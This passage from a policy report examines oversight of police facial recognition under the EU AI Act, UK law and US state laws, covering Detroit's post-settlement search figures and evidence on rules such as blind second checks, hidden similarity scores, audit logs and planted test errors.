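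The deadline for older systems could matter most to the police. A system already in use when the high-risk rules begin is covered only if its design later changes, according to Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. Public authorities have until August 2030 to comply, according to a timeline from FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation. A face search system that police buy in 2027 and leave unchanged might therefore be exempt from the oversight rules for almost three years after they start.

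The amendments also weakened a training duty that was already in force. Employers previously had to do their best to ensure that staff who used AI knew enough about it. They now must take measures to "support the development" of that knowledge, but need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. The reason given in the amending law is that the stricter duty was a burden, especially for small businesses. That is a weak reason to relax it for the police, given that about a third of the British database users who answered the Home Office survey were wrong or unsure about whether a match met the legal standard for evidence.

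### Meaningful involvement in British law

The AI Act does not bind British police, and the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 made it easier for them to use fully automated decisions. Previously, police could make a fully automated decision with serious adverse effects on someone only where the law required or authorised it. The 2025 Act generally allows such decisions with safeguards, such as telling the person about the decision and letting them challenge it. It keeps a stricter rule for decisions that use sensitive data, including biometric data that identifies someone.

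The Act also defines an automated decision as one with no "meaningful human involvement". This is useful because an officer who approves every output without thinking should not be able to turn an automated decision into a human one. However, the Act gives little guidance on what counts as meaningful. It requires decision-makers to consider how far the decision relies on profiling, but sets no minimum for time, evidence or freedom to disagree.

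Statewatch's *Submission to Home Office consultation on a new legal framework* calls for Parliament to reverse these changes. The civil liberties group also objects to what it describes as the removal of the requirement to keep logs, but the change removed only the duty to log why police consulted someone's data. They must still log when they consulted it and, where possible, who did. The reason could be a single vague word, so the old duty may not have revealed much, but its removal makes it harder to reconstruct what an officer was thinking.

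In November 2026 the government announced a new law on facial recognition. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) says police could use the technology only where they believe wanted people might be present, and would need independent tests for bias by age, gender and race. A new watchdog would advise on standards and, in extreme cases, could ask a court to stop a force from using the technology. It would also take over and extend the work of existing oversight bodies, according to the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026).

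These measures concern the software and where police use it. The announcement doesn't explain how an officer should check a match, although a planned code of practice might. Biometric Update reports that participants in the government's public consultation asked for more specific measures: regular audits, special training in handling misidentifications, and consequences for deliberate misuse.

The case of Shaun Thompson shows why that training matters. In February 2024, live facial recognition in London matched him with a picture of his brother. Officers stopped and questioned him, then threatened him with arrest when he would not give his fingerprints, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition rollout widens as police oversight rules take shape*. Mistaking him for his brother was understandable, but the officers should have treated Thompson's denial as a reason to doubt the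 alert rather than pressing him to prove who he was.

Thompson and the director of Big Brother Watch challenged the Metropolitan Police's policy in court. The High Court dismissed the case in April 2026, finding that the revised policy placed sufficient legal limits on the force. A policy can meet that standard even if some officers handle alerts badly.

As Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, William Webster currently oversees police use of both technologies. He welcomed the government's plan, but in his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026) he asks which safeguards will be in the law itself and which only in the code, what "meaningful oversight" will look like, and whether the watchdog will have enough money. Big Brother Watch objects that breaking a code of practice has few legal consequences. It wants police to stop expanding their use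 of the technology until the safeguards exist.

In mid-November, the government had not yet put the bill before Parliament.

### State laws on corroboration

Some American states have turned the advice to corroborate a face match into law. Under Maryland's 2024 law, a match can contribute to probable cause only if additional, independently obtained evidence supports it. The law came too late to help Kimberlee Williams. The Montgomery County detective had only the match and a personal comparison of two photographs, and that comparison shouldn't count as independent evidence. But the warrant application didn't mention the face search, so even under the new law the judge might not have known to ask for more evidence.

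Virginia went further in 2022 by barring police from using a face match to establish probable cause in a warrant application, so officers must have sufficient grounds without it. This prevents a judge from being swayed by a figure like the "93% match" in Robert Dillon's case, but it also means the judge may never learn that police found the suspect by searching for a lookalike. If the remaining evidence is a line-up, the judge needs to know how the suspect was found to understand how little the line-up may be worth.

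A better rule would require police to disclose the search and prove their case without it. The judge could then discount any evidence that repeats the match.

### Detroit after the settlement

Detroit's settlement with Robert Williams, reached in June 2024, deals with line-ups directly. Its main terms are:

- Police may not arrest someone based solely on a face match, or on a match followed directly by a line-up.
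- They may not put a matched person in a line-up without independent and reliable evidence linking that person to the crime.
- Officers must receive training in the technology's risks, including its higher error rates for people of colour.
- The police must review cases since 2017 in which they used facial recognition to obtain an arrest warrant.

The line-up rule is the most important change. Detroit's 2019 policy had already limited searches to violent crimes and home invasions, and treated a match only as a lead. Police still arrested Porcha Woodruff in 2023, after a witness picked her from a line-up. Under the settlement, police would have needed other evidence before showing the witness her picture.

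Detroit's use of the technology then almost stopped. Biometric Update's *Tighter policies lead to fewer facial recognition searches for Detroit police* gives the figures:

| Year | Searches |
|---|---|
| 2021 | 136 |
| 2023 | 100 |
| 2024 | 28 |
| 2025 | 9 |

All nine searches in 2025 were for Black men, and one produced a lead. Three concerned murders, three aggravated assaults and two robberies.

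The settlement probably explains much of the fall, but the lawsuits may have made officers cautious before it took effect. Detroit has spent nothing on facial recognition since 2022, but it can use the Michigan State Police's system, so lack of access doesn't explain the fall. Officers may also have decided that a search was no longer worth the effort, because they now need independent evidence before they can do much with a match.

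The figures show that police searched less, but they can't show that officers judge matches better. All three of Detroit's known misidentifications came before the settlement, and one of them was among the 100 searches in 2023. At a rate of one wrongful arrest per 100 searches, nine searches a year would lead to one about every eleven years:

9 × 1/100 = 0.09 wrongful arrests a year

A few years without wrongful arrests would be weak evidence that the checks work well, because officers may have become more careful or may have just stopped searching. For the people whom police might have wrongly arrested, though, the reason makes no difference.

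Fewer searches also mean fewer leads. Police made 91 fewer searches in 2025 than in 2023. If those searches had succeeded as often as the ones in 2025, the city would have lost about ten leads a year. This estimate is rough because it is based on one successful search, and it could be too low if police now reserve the technology for their hardest cases. The 91 searches probably also concerned serious crimes, because the policy allowed no others.

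Ten leads would produce fewer than ten additional solved crimes, however, because some would point to the wrong person and detectives might solve some of the cases without a search. Victoria Camille, who sits on the board that oversees Detroit's police, called the low number of searches a good thing because the technology should be a last resort. Limiting searches is a reasonable choice for a city with three known wrongful identifications, but the search figures don't show how much it harmed crime victims. To find out, Detroit would need to compare how many similar crimes its police solved before and after the settlement.

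A city could keep Detroit's line-up rule and still run many more searches, because the rule applies to what police do with a match. Detectives would have to be prepared to find other evidence.

### Evidence on the working rules

Other rules try to improve the check itself. Only some of the evidence comes from police.

| Rule | Nearest evidence | Who took part |
|---|---|---|
| Record a judgment before seeing the output | Kennedy and colleagues: in 79% of cases, people who had already made a forecast stayed closer to it than to the advice | 1,019 people, about 300 with law enforcement experience |
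| Keep the second checker unaware of the first answer | Howard and colleagues: a "same person" label made people accept a weaker resemblance | Paid volunteers |
| Hide similarity scores | Stewart and Kukucka: scores changed how similar faces seemed, but not whom people picked | Members of the public |
| Hide personal details | Lee: officers' predictions showed no racial gap when they couldn't see race | Police officers |
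| Give reasons for agreeing | Mosier and colleagues: making pilots more accountable had no significant effect | Pilots |
| Plant known errors | Dror and Wertheim: test cases hidden in ordinary work revealed examiners' mistakes | Fingerprint examiners |

Kennedy's result is encouraging but doesn't prove that recording a judgment first makes people more independent. Everyone in the experiment made a forecast first, so it had no comparison group that saw the advice straight away. The rule could also entrench a bad judgment. In Lee's study, white officers who had already made a prediction did not significantly change it after seeing the algorithm's.

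The rule would still leave a useful record of who changed their mind after seeing the output, and in which direction. An investigator could compare the faces before hearing which one the operator had chosen. An officer beside a camera van can't follow this rule, because the alert is the first thing to draw attention to the passer-by.

Blind checks have a stronger rationale. If two independent checkers each catch 80% of wrong matches, 4% get past both. If knowing the operator's answer halved the second checker's success rate, 12% would get through. The halving is hypothetical, but the label experiment suggests that the problem is real.

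For the check to be blind, the investigator should see the whole list of candidates in a different order, because sending only one candidate reveals the operator's choice even if the operator's name and comments are hidden. The investigator should also sometimes see a list from which the operator rejected everyone. Otherwise, the investigator would know that every list contained a face that had convinced a colleague. This takes longer, so a force could reserve it for matches that might lead to an arrest.

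The case for hiding scores is weaker, because seeing them did not change whom people picked. A force could show an operator the scores after the operator has compared the faces, when they might prompt a second look at an overlooked candidate. It has more reason to remove them before sending a match to an investigator or a judge, who may mistake a score for the chance that police have the right person.

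Criminal records should also stay hidden during the comparison, since they seemed to sway the people in Stewart and Kukucka's study. Lee's result with real officers also supports withholding information that people could misuse. The detective can consult the record afterwards, when deciding what else to investigate.

Requiring reasons only when officers disagree with the tool, as Spain did, makes agreement the easy choice. Requiring reasons for agreement too would remove that advantage, but officers could soon learn to write "visually confirmed" every time. Officers should have to record facts that a supervisor can check, such as where the suspect was at the time and what evidence did not come from the search. The Dutch police experiment found no effect from the software's explanations, but it did not test what happens when officers have to explain themselves.

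Logs can show whether an operator had time to check each match. If an operator approved 50 matches in five minutes, the comparisons were inadequate, whether or not anyone can prove automation bias. But logs change behaviour only if someone reads them, and 31 of the 43 forces in England and Wales failed to show that they had done their required audits.

Police also need to keep logs for long enough. The EU generally requires at least six months, but the period must also suit the system's purpose. Police arrested Robert Dillon more than eight months after the face search that identified him. A force that deleted its logs after six months could have lost the evidence of how the search worked before Dillon had a lawyer to ask for it.

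Planting known errors is the best way for a police force to find out whether people are checking, because the force knows the right answers in advance. Airports similarly insert images of fake weapons into baggage scans. A force could add wrong candidates to an operator's ordinary queue and withdraw them before anyone acted on them. The tests might also keep people alert when real errors are rare, but Dror and Wertheim did not measure this.

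A few tests are enough to identify the worst checkers. In a test with ten planted errors, someone who typically catches half would catch eight or more about 5% of the time, and someone who approves everything would catch none. Forces would still have to vary the tests so that staff could not recognise them. Some officers might, for example, recognise the absurd sentences that Axon inserts in draft reports.

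A force could also use planted errors to test the other rules. A face search unit could run a randomised trial, as police in Manchester, New Hampshire, did with Draft One. The unit would send half of its matches to a second checker who knew the operator's answer, and half to one who did not. It would plant the same wrong faces in both groups and count how many the checkers missed in each.
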